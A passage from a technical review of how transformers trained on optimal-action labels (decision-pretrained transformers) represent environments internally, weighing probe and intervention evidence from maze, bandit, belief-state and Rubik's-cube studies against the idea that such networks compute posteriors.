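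Displacement lets a model take shortcuts that don't appear in its context. Suppose the recorded agent walked one step east, one north and one west from a certain cell, and then found the reward. East and west cancel, so the reward is one step north of the starting cell. A model that adds up the moves can get there in one step, while a model that can only retrace recorded steps needs three.

The trained network took at least one such shortcut in over 60 percent of test runs, compared with 2 percent by chance. This is behavioural evidence that the network combines recorded moves into something like a map. The result isn't evidence for or against posterior sampling, because every environment consistent with the example has its goal one step north, so an ideal posterior sampler would take the shortcut too.

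To find out which information the network depends on, Fang and Rajan blocked attention to selected context tokens, one layer at a time. Blocking tokens near the query state or near the goal hurt performance only when done in the second layer. The network evidently collects what it needs about both places in that layer, where the angle to the goal also becomes readable.

These results are consistent with each layer computing a different part of the solution, though they don't prove it. The first layer could combine the earlier moves to work out where in the room each recorded step took place. At the query token, the second layer could retrieve the locations of the query's cell and the goal, then take the difference to get the direction to the goal. The third layer would turn this direction into an action.

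Decoding shows that a direction is present, and blocking shows that the second layer depends on certain tokens. But blocking removes everything those tokens contain, including the raw sensory codes. Neither result shows that the network acts on the direction the decoder reads. A stronger experiment would change the decoded direction from north to east, leave the rest of the vector alone, and check whether the agent then moved east.

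### Path tags in the tree maze

The tree maze has a simple solution despite its size. The goal is six forks below the entrance, and the agent has to turn left or right only at the six states on the way down to it. At the 120 states that are not on the path to the goal, the correct move is to go back towards the entrance.

Average accuracy is a poor measure here because a network that always went back would choose correctly in 94 percent of the states but never reach the goal from the entrance. To get there, a network has to recognize the six exceptions and store the correct turn for each.

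Fang and Rajan found that the vectors of context tokens on the path between entrance and goal become distinct from those of other tokens, tagging them as part of the path. The tags spread outwards from the goal. A recorded step into the goal is easy to recognize because it contains the reward. The model can then identify a step that shares a state with it as the next part of the path, and so on towards the entrance.

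The evidence for the tags comes from decoding, but an intervention shows how the network could use them. In the last layer, the network needs only the context tokens that contain the query state, not the reward token, the rest of the path or the other branches. So either those tokens already contain enough information to determine the action by then, or the query token picked up the rest in an earlier layer.

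Fang and Rajan propose that the network caches intermediate computations in its context tokens. Each token begins as the record of one step. As it passes through the layers, it acquires information that the step didn't contain, such as whether the step lies on the route to the goal. When the query arrives, the network finds the tokens that match it and reads the cached result from them.

The direction of attention limits which tokens could carry such tags. On its way down, the recorded agent passes five forks before it steps from the sixth into the goal. If attention runs only backwards, the tokens for those first five forks cannot carry a tag, because the reward comes after them. The token for the step into the goal can, and so can tokens from the way back or from later visits. A context that ends when the agent reaches the goal would therefore be a strong test of the account, because it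 would identify the path completely, but only the token for the last step could carry a tag.

### Evidence against value learning and path planning

Fang and Rajan tested separately for two standard families of algorithm that could explain how these networks find the goal: those that learn a value for each state or action, and those that search for a route through a map. They concluded that neither describes what the networks do.

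*Value learning* estimates future reward, as SARSA does. Its common form is temporal-difference learning, in which each recorded step moves a state's estimate towards the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. This method was a serious candidate because Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2025) had argued in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* that a transformer can perform these updates within a single pass.

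Suppose all value estimates start at zero and each round updates every recorded step once, at the same time. In the first round, only the state just before the goal gains value. The state before that gains value in the second round, and the entrance of the tree maze does in the sixth. In a three-layer network, the context tokens pass through only two layers before the last layer reads them, so with one round of updates per layer, value would have reached only two of the six forks.

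Shortcuts are also hard to explain as value learning. An algorithm that estimates the value of each recorded action has no estimate for a step that nobody took. It could choose such a step only by generalizing from other places in the room, and that choice would then depend in large part on the map.

The spreading tags are weaker evidence against value learning than they may seem, because value also spreads outwards from a goal. A token tagged "on the path, turn left" is hard to distinguish from one that stores a high value for turning left, though the two should vary differently across states. With a discount of 0.9, value should fall by a tenth with each step from the goal, both on and off the path, while a path tag need only separate six states from the rest. The case against value learning therefore depends mainly on Fang and Rajan's direct tests for it, though the network's depth and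 the shortcuts also support it.

*Path planning* would begin when the query arrives. The network would start at the query state, look up its neighbours, then their neighbours, and continue until it found the reward. In the tree maze, the longest route takes 12 steps, from one bottom state up to the entrance and down to another. The longest route in the gridworld takes eight. A search that advances one state per layer could not cover these routes in three layers.

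In the tree maze, the last layer needed only tokens that contained the query state. If it were still searching along a route, it would also need the tokens for the states in between, and blocking its access to them should harm it. This result alone rules out a search in the last layer, but not in earlier layers.

The conclusion applies to planning at decision time, and cached computations replace some of that planning. The tree-maze network finds the path to the goal while it processes the context, before it receives the state in which it must act. The gridworld network can get a direction from its map by subtraction, without simulating a route.

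### What the results imply for posterior sampling

A posterior over environments would assign a probability to each possible goal and layout. Fang and Rajan instead decoded a position, an angle and membership of a path, each of which has a single correct value in a given environment. None of their decoders had a distribution as its target.

The choice of contexts makes this difference hard to detect. The decoding analysis left out environments whose context never included the reward. In the remaining contexts, the goal's location relative to other visited states is known, so a posterior over goals would put nearly all its weight on one goal. A decoder would therefore find almost the same information in a network with a full posterior as in a network that stores only its best guess.

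Contexts without a reward would distinguish a network that represents a posterior from one that represents only a best guess. The posterior would be spread over the cells that the recorded agent had not visited, as in Dark Room, while a best-guess network would represent one of those cells or none. Each vector has 512 dimensions, which is enough for the full distribution, since the probabilities of 25 cells take 24 independent numbers and those of the tree maze's 64 possible goals take 63.

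Running the existing direction decoder on these contexts would help only a little. If it predicts the direction as an east–west and a north–south coordinate, the best prediction under uncertainty is the average. When the goal is due east with probability 0.75 and due west with probability 0.25, the average points east with length 0.5. The average is the same when the goal is equally likely to lie 60 degrees to either side of east. A short predicted vector would therefore suggest uncertainty but wouldn't identify the belief.

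The room's geometry could appear gradually because the network's belief grows firmer as evidence comes in, or because similarity is averaged over many contexts. If the network has a perfect map in half of the contexts and no map in the others, the average will be intermediate even though no single context produces an intermediate belief. Telling these explanations apart requires comparing the representation with the exact posterior over layouts in each context.

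Some uncertainty can remain even after the reward has appeared. If the query cell never occurs in the context and its code doesn't resemble those of its neighbours, the model can only narrow the agent's location to the unvisited cells, and the best action depends on which of them the agent is in. Such queries would be another place to look for a graded belief, in this case about the agent's location.

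Fang and Rajan examined how the networks behave when the reward is removed from the context, but this is evidence about the networks' actions. It also needs careful interpretation as a test of Bayesian inference. If the researcher sets the reward to zero but leaves the visit to the goal in the record, the context falsely indicates that the goal is somewhere else. An ideal DPT would then avoid the true goal and favour places the recorded agent had not visited. If the agent had visited every possible goal location, no environment would fit the context and the theorem would give no prediction.

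Even an exact action posterior would produce strange behaviour in the tree maze when the context contains no reward. Suppose the context covers the upper six levels and none of the 64 bottom states, each of which is equally likely to be the goal. At a state $k$ levels below the entrance, the probability that the goal lies below it is $2^{-k}$. A model that sampled from the exact posterior would therefore go back up with probability 1/2 one level down, 7/8 three levels down and 31/32 five levels down.

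An agent that samples a new action at every step would reach the bottom without turning back in only one descent in 32,768. An agent using posterior sampling would draw one bottom state and walk to it in six steps. An ordinary DPT could therefore hesitate near the entrance even if its probabilities were correct, and a researcher who saw only the behaviour might mistake this for confusion.

### Which reading the cached computations favour

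The maze networks don't neatly fit either the strong reading of the theorem (infer a distribution over environments, then act) or the amortised one (map the context straight to actions), and the evidence from the two mazes favours somewhat different readings.

The gridworld network looks more like a system that infers the environment and then solves it. The maze layout, the agent's position and the direction of the goal can all be read from the network, and these describe the environment in a way that could serve many queries. But each is a single value, so if the network infers anything in the sense of the strong reading, the evidence so far shows it inferring one environment rather than a set of weighted alternatives.

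In the tree maze, the cached information is closer to a finished policy. A token that marks its state as a place to turn left already contains the action for that state, so the last layer only has to retrieve it. This resembles the amortised reading, except that the network must compute the actions for each new maze as it processes the context. The codes are new, so the weights could not have stored the actions during training.

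Placing the query last also rules out one form of the amortised reading, because the context tokens can't compute a summary specific to the query, whereas in Lee and colleagues' design they could. Together with the query's own processing, the context tokens have to support a correct answer at any state, but this doesn't force them to encode a posterior. Each token still contains its original step, and the model can in principle combine these raw records when it processes the query.

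The tree maze allows a clear test between the possibilities. Suppose the recorded agent has found no reward in either of two contexts. In the first, 16 bottom states could still hold the reward, four on the left side of the entrance and 12 on the right. In the second, only four could, one on the left and three on the right. In both contexts, the correct output at the entrance is left with probability 0.25 and right with probability 0.75.

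A network that caches graded policies would store these two probabilities in the tokens that contain the entrance. Its cache would need to differ between the contexts only at states further down, where the correct actions differ. A network that keeps an environment posterior should also represent the probability of each remaining goal, which is 1/16 in one context and 1/4 in the other, and a probe might find this in a single vector. A network that only tags a known path would write no tags in either context, because no path is known yet.

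An intervention could then test whether the network uses a graded cache. If it does, raising the stored chance of a goal on the left from 0.25 to 0.5 in the tokens that contain the entrance should make the agent turn left half the time when queried there. If the tokens hold separate policies, this edit should not change the agent's choices in a distant branch. If they share one belief about the goal, editing it should change the agent's choices wherever the correct action depends on that belief.

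### Other networks trained to decide

As of October 2026, Fang and Rajan's study of two kinds of maze appears to be the only published internal analysis of a DPT or any other model trained on optimal-action labels, and it doesn't decode a posterior over environments. The lack of other analyses is most surprising for bandits, where the exact posterior is easiest to calculate.

The most closely related work is *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* by Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), which studies transformers that interact with their environment. They describe a learning algorithm by three parts: a state that summarizes the evidence, a rule that updates the state, and a rule that chooses an action based on the state. Thompson sampling fits this description, with a posterior as its state. They prove that a transformer can imitate any sufficiently regular algorithm of this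 kind over $H$ rounds to any chosen accuracy, with a depth that grows at most in proportion to $H$. Their construction reserves a token in each round as workspace for the state.

Wu and colleagues trained transformers to imitate three algorithms: UCB, Q-learning (a form of value learning) and Bayes DP, which plans optimally with an exact posterior. They report reconstructing the algorithms' states as well as their actions. The state of Bayes DP includes a posterior, so this reconstruction is the closest published counterpart to decoding a belief from a DPT.

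The training labels set the two cases apart. The problem for Bayes DP is to identify a hidden target by calling tools that give noisy evidence about it. If a tool is right 80 percent of the time and has been called once, two equally likely targets now have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. Answering at once succeeds with probability 0.8. With a discount of 0.95 per call, calling again and then once more if the results disagree is worth

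$$0.95 \times 0.64 + 0.95^2 \times 0.256 \approx 0.84,$$

so Bayes DP calls the tool again when its budget allows. A DPT-style label would simply be the true target, which the labeler knows and the agent doesn't. A network that imitates Bayes DP gets labels computed from a posterior, while a DPT has to learn its probabilities from the proportions of different labels.

Wu and colleagues also provide a better behavioural test than regret. They search for histories in which candidate algorithms choose differently, and fix this set before looking at the transformer. They then measure the average total variation distance between the transformer and each candidate on these histories. If every two candidates are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart and the transformer is within $\varepsilon$ of one, that candidate is the unique closest match.

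Whether a model can be distinguished from a greedy one depends on the histories used to test it. In the bandit with environments A and B, greedy choice and Thompson sampling differ by 0.2 after a single pull of arm 1, but by 0.001 once arm 1 has five more successes than failures. A model within 0.05 of Thompson sampling can therefore be distinguished from a greedy one on the short histories but not on the long ones. Wu and colleagues add that the closest match describes the model's policy and doesn't identify a unique internal algorithm.

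Other work explicitly trains networks to estimate the missing quantity. *In-Context Curiosity* (Yang and Chen, 2025) adds a trained predictor of each arm's average reward to a bandit DPT, to help it generalize beyond its training data. *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025) uses a separate inference network to guess the best arm, and one of its baselines performs posterior sampling with that network's output. These results don't show that an ordinary DPT forms such an estimate without being trained to.

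Researchers have looked more directly for beliefs and summaries of evidence in networks that predict sequences. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) finds that transformers trained to predict walks on a grid linearly encode sufficient statistics. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) decodes a posterior over tasks and intervenes on the vector that carries it.

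## Evidence of environment inference inside transformers trained on other objectives

The clearest evidence that transformers represent posteriors internally comes from models trained to predict the next symbol in a sequence. When researchers define the process that generates the symbols, they can compute the correct posterior after every context and compare it with the network's activations. These results are relevant to DPTs only if training on optimal actions leads to similar representations.

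### Belief states in next-symbol predictors

The experiments in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* use hidden Markov processes, in which a hidden state changes at every step and emits a symbol as it changes. The observer sees only the symbols, and the belief state here is the observer's posterior over the hidden states.

One of the paper's examples is a process that repeatedly emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit. An observer who starts at an unknown point gives each of the three steps a probability of 1/3. To update on a symbol, the observer multiplies each step's probability by the chance that the step would emit that symbol, shifts the probabilities forward one step, and rescales them to sum to 1. If the first symbol is a 0, the next is the fixed 1 with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3.

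After the context 01, the next symbol is certainly the random bit. After 10, it is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. These beliefs differ, but both give 0 and 1 a probability of one half. If the next symbol is 0, the one after it must be 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. A model that merged the two contexts would therefore predict the next symbol just as well, but could not reliably predict the one after it.

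To look for such beliefs, the researchers trained a transformer on a process, computed the exact belief for every context, and fitted a linear map from the residual stream to the belief. Their main test process, Mess3, has three hidden states, and its possible beliefs form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. The same fractal appeared when the researchers used the fitted map to project the network's 64-dimensional vectors onto a plane. A map fitted on 20 percent of the data worked about as well on the rest. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the contexts, the map fitted to them sent every point to the centre of the triangle.

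Mess3 is a weak test in one respect, because the belief can be calculated from the correct next-symbol probabilities. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) distinguishes the two by defining a matrix that maps each belief to next-symbol probabilities, and in Mess3 this matrix is invertible.

The 2024 experiments included a harder process, in which every third bit depends on the two random bits before it. It has 36 possible beliefs, many with identical next-symbol probabilities. Distances between the network's representations of these beliefs closely matched distances between the true beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$), and matched distances between next-symbol probabilities much less well ($R^2 = 0.31$). So the network represented differences between beliefs that were not needed to predict the next symbol.

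The linear map recovered these beliefs only when the researchers joined the vectors from all layers into one long vector. A probe on the last layer alone would have missed them, and the same could happen when probing a DPT.

### Separate beliefs about separate parts

A posterior over environments can take many numbers to specify. If a bandit has five arms with ten possible payout rates each, there are 100,000 possible environments, and the posterior has 99,999 independent numbers. But if the arms are independent under the prior, pulling one reveals nothing about the others, so the same information fits in one posterior per arm, with 45 independent numbers in total.

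Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether a transformer learns separate beliefs about several hidden processes or one joint belief. They ran five processes side by side and gave each combination of outputs its own symbol, 432 in all, with nothing in the symbols to indicate the five parts. A belief about the state of one process takes two independent numbers, so five separate beliefs would take 10 dimensions and a joint belief would take 242.

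After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the activations, whereas a joint belief would have needed 135. Linear maps recovered all five separate beliefs, and the directions for different processes were nearly at right angles. The activation vectors in the main experiment had 120 dimensions, too few for the joint belief, but networks with 480 gave similar results.

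The output layer partly explains this low dimensionality. When the processes are independent, the log-probability of a symbol is the sum of five terms, one per process. Three of the processes have three possible outputs and two have four, so the correct logits vary in at most 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12 directions. An accurate model of these data therefore needs only a low-dimensional final vector. As in Mess3, each process's next-output probabilities also determine its belief.

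Shai and colleagues avoided this difficulty in a second experiment by replacing some of the symbols with random ones. This makes beliefs about the five processes depend on each other, so keeping a separate belief about each one loses information. The networks still settled at about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps and expanded only later. Transformers seem to represent the beliefs separately at first, even when this makes them less accurate.

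The arms in Lee and colleagues' bandits are independent, so a DPT could keep a separate belief for each arm without losing information. In Dark Room, the goal's row and column start out independent but become dependent once the agent rules out a visited cell. Suppose the agent has found no goal in the top-left cell of a 2 × 2 room. The other three cells each have probability 1/3, so a network that kept separate beliefs for rows and columns would give the top row and the left column 1/3 each. Multiplying these beliefs gives the top-left cell 1/9 instead of zero, and the bottom-right cell 4/9 instead of 1/3. In the full 10 × 10 room, separate beliefs would take 18 numbers, which fit easily in the DPT's 32-dimensional vectors. If the network used them, a probe for the exact posterior over cells would fail even though the network had a usable belief about the goal.

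### Goals decoded from expert behaviour

*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) uses training closer to a DPT's, because the main targets are an expert's actions. The expert moves through a 7 × 7 grid with eight coloured cells and must visit certain colours in order. Each route has three subgoals, each of which is one of four fixed pairs of colours. The transformer predicts the expert's next action from the record so far, which contains no rewards and no statement of the goal. It has to infer the goal from the expert's movements, and compliance keeps that kind of evidence out of a DPT's context.

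The researchers trained a linear probe at each layer to predict the expert's current subgoal. Accuracy was about 30 percent in the early layers and rose to about 50 percent roughly halfway through the six-layer network. The four subgoals occur equally often in the training routes, so chance accuracy is 25 percent.

That baseline is lenient. In the list of 16 training routes, each subgoal is followed by only two of the others, equally often. An observer who knew which subgoal the expert had just completed could guess the next one correctly half the time before the expert took a step. Once the expert reached the first colour of a pair, the observer would know the whole pair. If every leg of a route takes equally long, an observer who had only a list of the colours visited so far would be right about 71 percent of the time. An exact posterior would do at least as well. The linear probe therefore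 recovers much less information than the context contains, and the rest may be missing from the network or stored in a form the probe can't read.

Kobayashi and colleagues describe the probe's four output probabilities as a belief distribution. But the probe was trained to predict the true subgoals, not posteriors, and the paper reports no comparison with an exact posterior. The experiment decoded a subgoal label, and the uncertainty in the probabilities could come from the probe itself. If the network stored a single guess that was right half the time, the best-fitting probe would give that guess 0.5 and each of the other three subgoals 1/6, which would look like a graded belief. The probability on the correct subgoal also rose as the expert continued, but this would happen with single guesses too if later guesses were right more often.

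Kobayashi and colleagues also trained, for each subgoal, a small linear adjustment to the residual stream that makes the model pursue that subgoal. By switching these adjustments on in sequence, they got the model to complete routes longer than those in training, with the subgoals in a new order. The adjustments worked best in the middle of the network, although the probe could read the subgoal all the way to the last layer. Since the researchers trained each adjustment to produce the behaviour, its success shows that a goal can be imposed at that depth, but it is weaker evidence that the network normally uses the estimate the probe reads to choose its actions.

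### What interventions add to probes

In *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025), Gupta, Leslie and colleagues ran a more direct test on transformers that solve Rubik's cubes. The model receives a scrambled cube followed by a list of moves and must predict the next move of an optimal solution. The input never shows the cube after a move, so the model has to track the cube's state itself. Some models learned only to predict optimal moves, while others also learned to predict the colour of every square, either beforehand or at the same time.

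Linear probes could decode the colours from the activations. To test whether the model relied on them, the researchers picked a different cube state that was equally far from solved but shared no good next move with the original. For each square, they removed the component of the activation along the probe's vector for the old colour and added the vector for the new colour. They did this at several layers, but not the last. They counted the intervention as a success if the model's top move was good for the new state.

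This design rules out several simple explanations. If the edit merely damaged the network, the network would only occasionally produce a good move for the substituted cube. The probe vectors represent colours, not moves, so the later layers must still compute a move from the new state. A DPT study could use almost the same procedure, substituting one goal location for another.

For both sizes of cube, models that had learned to predict the colours had higher probe accuracy and more successful interventions than models trained only on moves. The comparison somewhat favours the first group, because their extra training used linear classifiers for the same colours that the probes read. A model trained only on moves might track the cube in a nonlinear form that the probes would not detect and the edits would not change. Also, because the cube has one definite state at each step, swapping one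 state for another can't show whether a network would respond correctly to a shift in confidence from 60 percent to 40.

Other experiments do edit degrees of belief. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) studies networks that infer a hidden cause from its effects. Adding fixed amounts along the direction that encodes the belief shifted the model's predictions for the cause and for another of its effects together, by about as much as Bayes' rule requires. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) studies a transformer that predicts tokens produced by interacting agents. Replacing its belief about an agent with one from a different sequence made its predictions fit that sequence almost as accurately as if it had read the sequence. Both results pass a version of the strictest test proposed earlier for DPTs, which requires the output to change by the right amount.

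The edit matters because a probe can find a correct belief that no longer affects the model's answer. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026), a language model learned to make recommendations from beliefs about a user's preferences. Editing the belief at some depths changed the recommendation. In the upper layers, the correct belief could still be decoded, but the same kind of edit had no such effect.

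*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) returns to the Mess3 network, from which earlier work had decoded beliefs without testing whether the network used them. It argues that probes fitted without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) tend to favour features that behave wrongly under intervention. This can happen when two directions carry the same belief but later layers use only one. Training a probe for accuracy does not favour the direction in use, and an edit along the other changes nothing. Unless the researcher had tried several probes, a failed edit in a DPT could therefore mean either that the model does not use the belief or that the probe found the unused direction.

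### Memorised environments or a general rule

A posterior depends on a prior, and a network may learn a different prior from the one the researcher has in mind. Suppose the training data come from two urns, one with 80 percent red balls and one with 20 percent, and a new sample contains six red and four black balls. A Bayesian who knows the two urns gives the first a probability of 16/17 and puts the probability that the next ball is red at 0.76. One who considers every proportion of red equally likely puts it at 7/12, or 0.58.

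Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, call the first the memorising predictor and the second the generalising predictor. They trained transformers on urn problems, linear regression and classification, and varied the number of tasks in the training set. With few tasks the models behaved like the memorising predictor, and with many like the generalising one. With intermediate numbers of tasks, they generalised first and shifted gradually towards memorising as training continued.

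Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between fit and complexity. Memorising fits the training data better but is more complex, since the network has to store every task. A formula that weighs the two, with three adjustable constants, closely predicted the models' outputs throughout training. The formula uses only the models' behaviour, so it does not show how a network carries out either solution.

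*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* examines the internals of transformers trained on Markov chains, processes in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. Each training sequence came from one of $K$ chains. A two-layer transformer memorised the chains when there were fewer than about 94. With more, it first learned a general rule, then memorised the chains after enough further training, up to an estimated limit of about 7,000.

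The two solutions use different circuits. The memorising circuit turns each pair of neighbouring symbols into a vector and averages these vectors over the context to form what the researchers call a task vector. Using a linear decoder, they found that the task vector represents the posterior over chains and not just the frequencies of the pairs. When they replaced the task vector with one from a sequence generated by another chain, the model predicted by that chain's rules. This is close to the strong reading of the DPT theorem, in which the model infers a distribution over known environments and then acts on it.

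Averaging is a natural way to accumulate evidence, because a log-posterior is a sum with one term per observation. But a network that averages must also keep track of the number of observations. In the bandit with environments A and B, one success on arm 1 gives the same average as five in a row, but the probability of A is 0.8 after one success and 0.999 after five.

The generalising circuit contains no such vector. It is an *induction head*, a pair of attention layers that finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and retrieves what came next. If the current symbol is 3, the model predicts from the frequencies of the symbols that followed earlier 3s. In a long context, its predictions are close to those of a Bayesian with a prior over all possible chains. But the circuit uses only the statistics for the current symbol and doesn't need to weigh one chain against another. So a transformer's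 outputs can, in practice, be nearly Bayesian without any posterior over environments inside it.

The number of training environments is likely to matter in the same way for DPTs. A network trained on four environments, as in one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, can store all four, so it is the most promising place to look for a posterior over a list. Lee and colleagues' bandit model was trained on 100,000 examples with freshly drawn arms. It more plausibly uses a general rule based on pull counts and average rewards, and a search for a posterior over memorised bandits would probably fail. Their Dark Room model had only 80 training goals, below the threshold of 94, but it did well on goals that weren't in its training data, so it can't have relied on a memorised list alone. The thresholds of 94 and 7,000 were found for a particular network and family of chains, and there's no reason to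 expect the same numbers elsewhere.

### From predicting observations to choosing actions

Teoh and colleagues require a belief state $b$ to satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}[f(\text{future}) \mid b] = \mathbb{E}[f(\text{future}) \mid \text{past}]$$

for every bounded function $f$ of the future observations. A DPT's labels demand less. For them, a summary $z$ of the context $D$ is good enough if

$$P(a^* = a \mid z, D', s_{\text{query}}) = P(a^* = a \mid D, D', s_{\text{query}})$$

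for every action $a$, every query state and every further stretch of experience $D'$. The summary may drop anything that never affects the best action.

To see how much this can leave out, suppose the bandit with environments A and B also has a lamp. After each pull it flashes red or green, in a proportion that varies across environments independently of the arms. A model trained to predict the whole record has to estimate that proportion to predict the lamp well, but a DPT can ignore the lamp with no increase in its loss. A probe might decode an excellent posterior over that proportion from the predictor and find none in the DPT, even though both were trained perfectly on the same contexts.

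The objectives also differ in how they treat facts that do matter for the action. In the three-environment bandit with prior probabilities 0.05, 0.20 and 0.75, a DPT gives the same output for an empty context as for one success on each arm. A model that predicts rewards must give arm 2 a success probability of 0.20 for the empty context and 0.26 after one success on each arm, so its current output already depends on the relative probability of environments A and C.

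A bandit model that could predict the results of every arm perfectly would have extracted from the context everything the action posterior depends on, but a model could compute the action posterior without being able to predict every arm's results. Finding a posterior in a model that predicts results therefore shows that a transformer can compute one, but not that training on optimal actions would lead it to do so.

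Even for next-symbol training, the argument that a belief state must appear is not a proof. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* calls the implication "much less obvious" for transformers than for recurrent networks and treats it as a hypothesis to test by experiment. It also mentions a transformer with hand-set weights that solves the 36-belief process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

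The evidence on what action labels do in practice is limited and mixed. Gupta and colleagues gave one group of models only brief training on optimal moves. On the smaller cube, probes read the colours with 39 percent accuracy, but a modest amount of earlier training on state prediction raised this to 75 percent. The 39 percent figure is hard to interpret because those models solved almost no cubes and may have learned little of anything. In the grid experiments of Kobayashi and colleagues, predicting the next observation was a small additional part of the loss. When its weight was very low, some models completely failed to develop the goal representations that the adjustments rely on. The researchers suspect this is specific to their environment.

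By contrast, the maze models of Fang and Rajan learned only from optimal actions, yet position and direction could still be read from their activations. Training on action labels can evidently produce a representation of the environment when choosing the action depends on one. This result does not establish whether such training also produces a posterior. A direct test would be to train two copies of a transformer on the same bandit contexts, one to predict rewards and the other to name the best arm, and run the same probes and edits on both.
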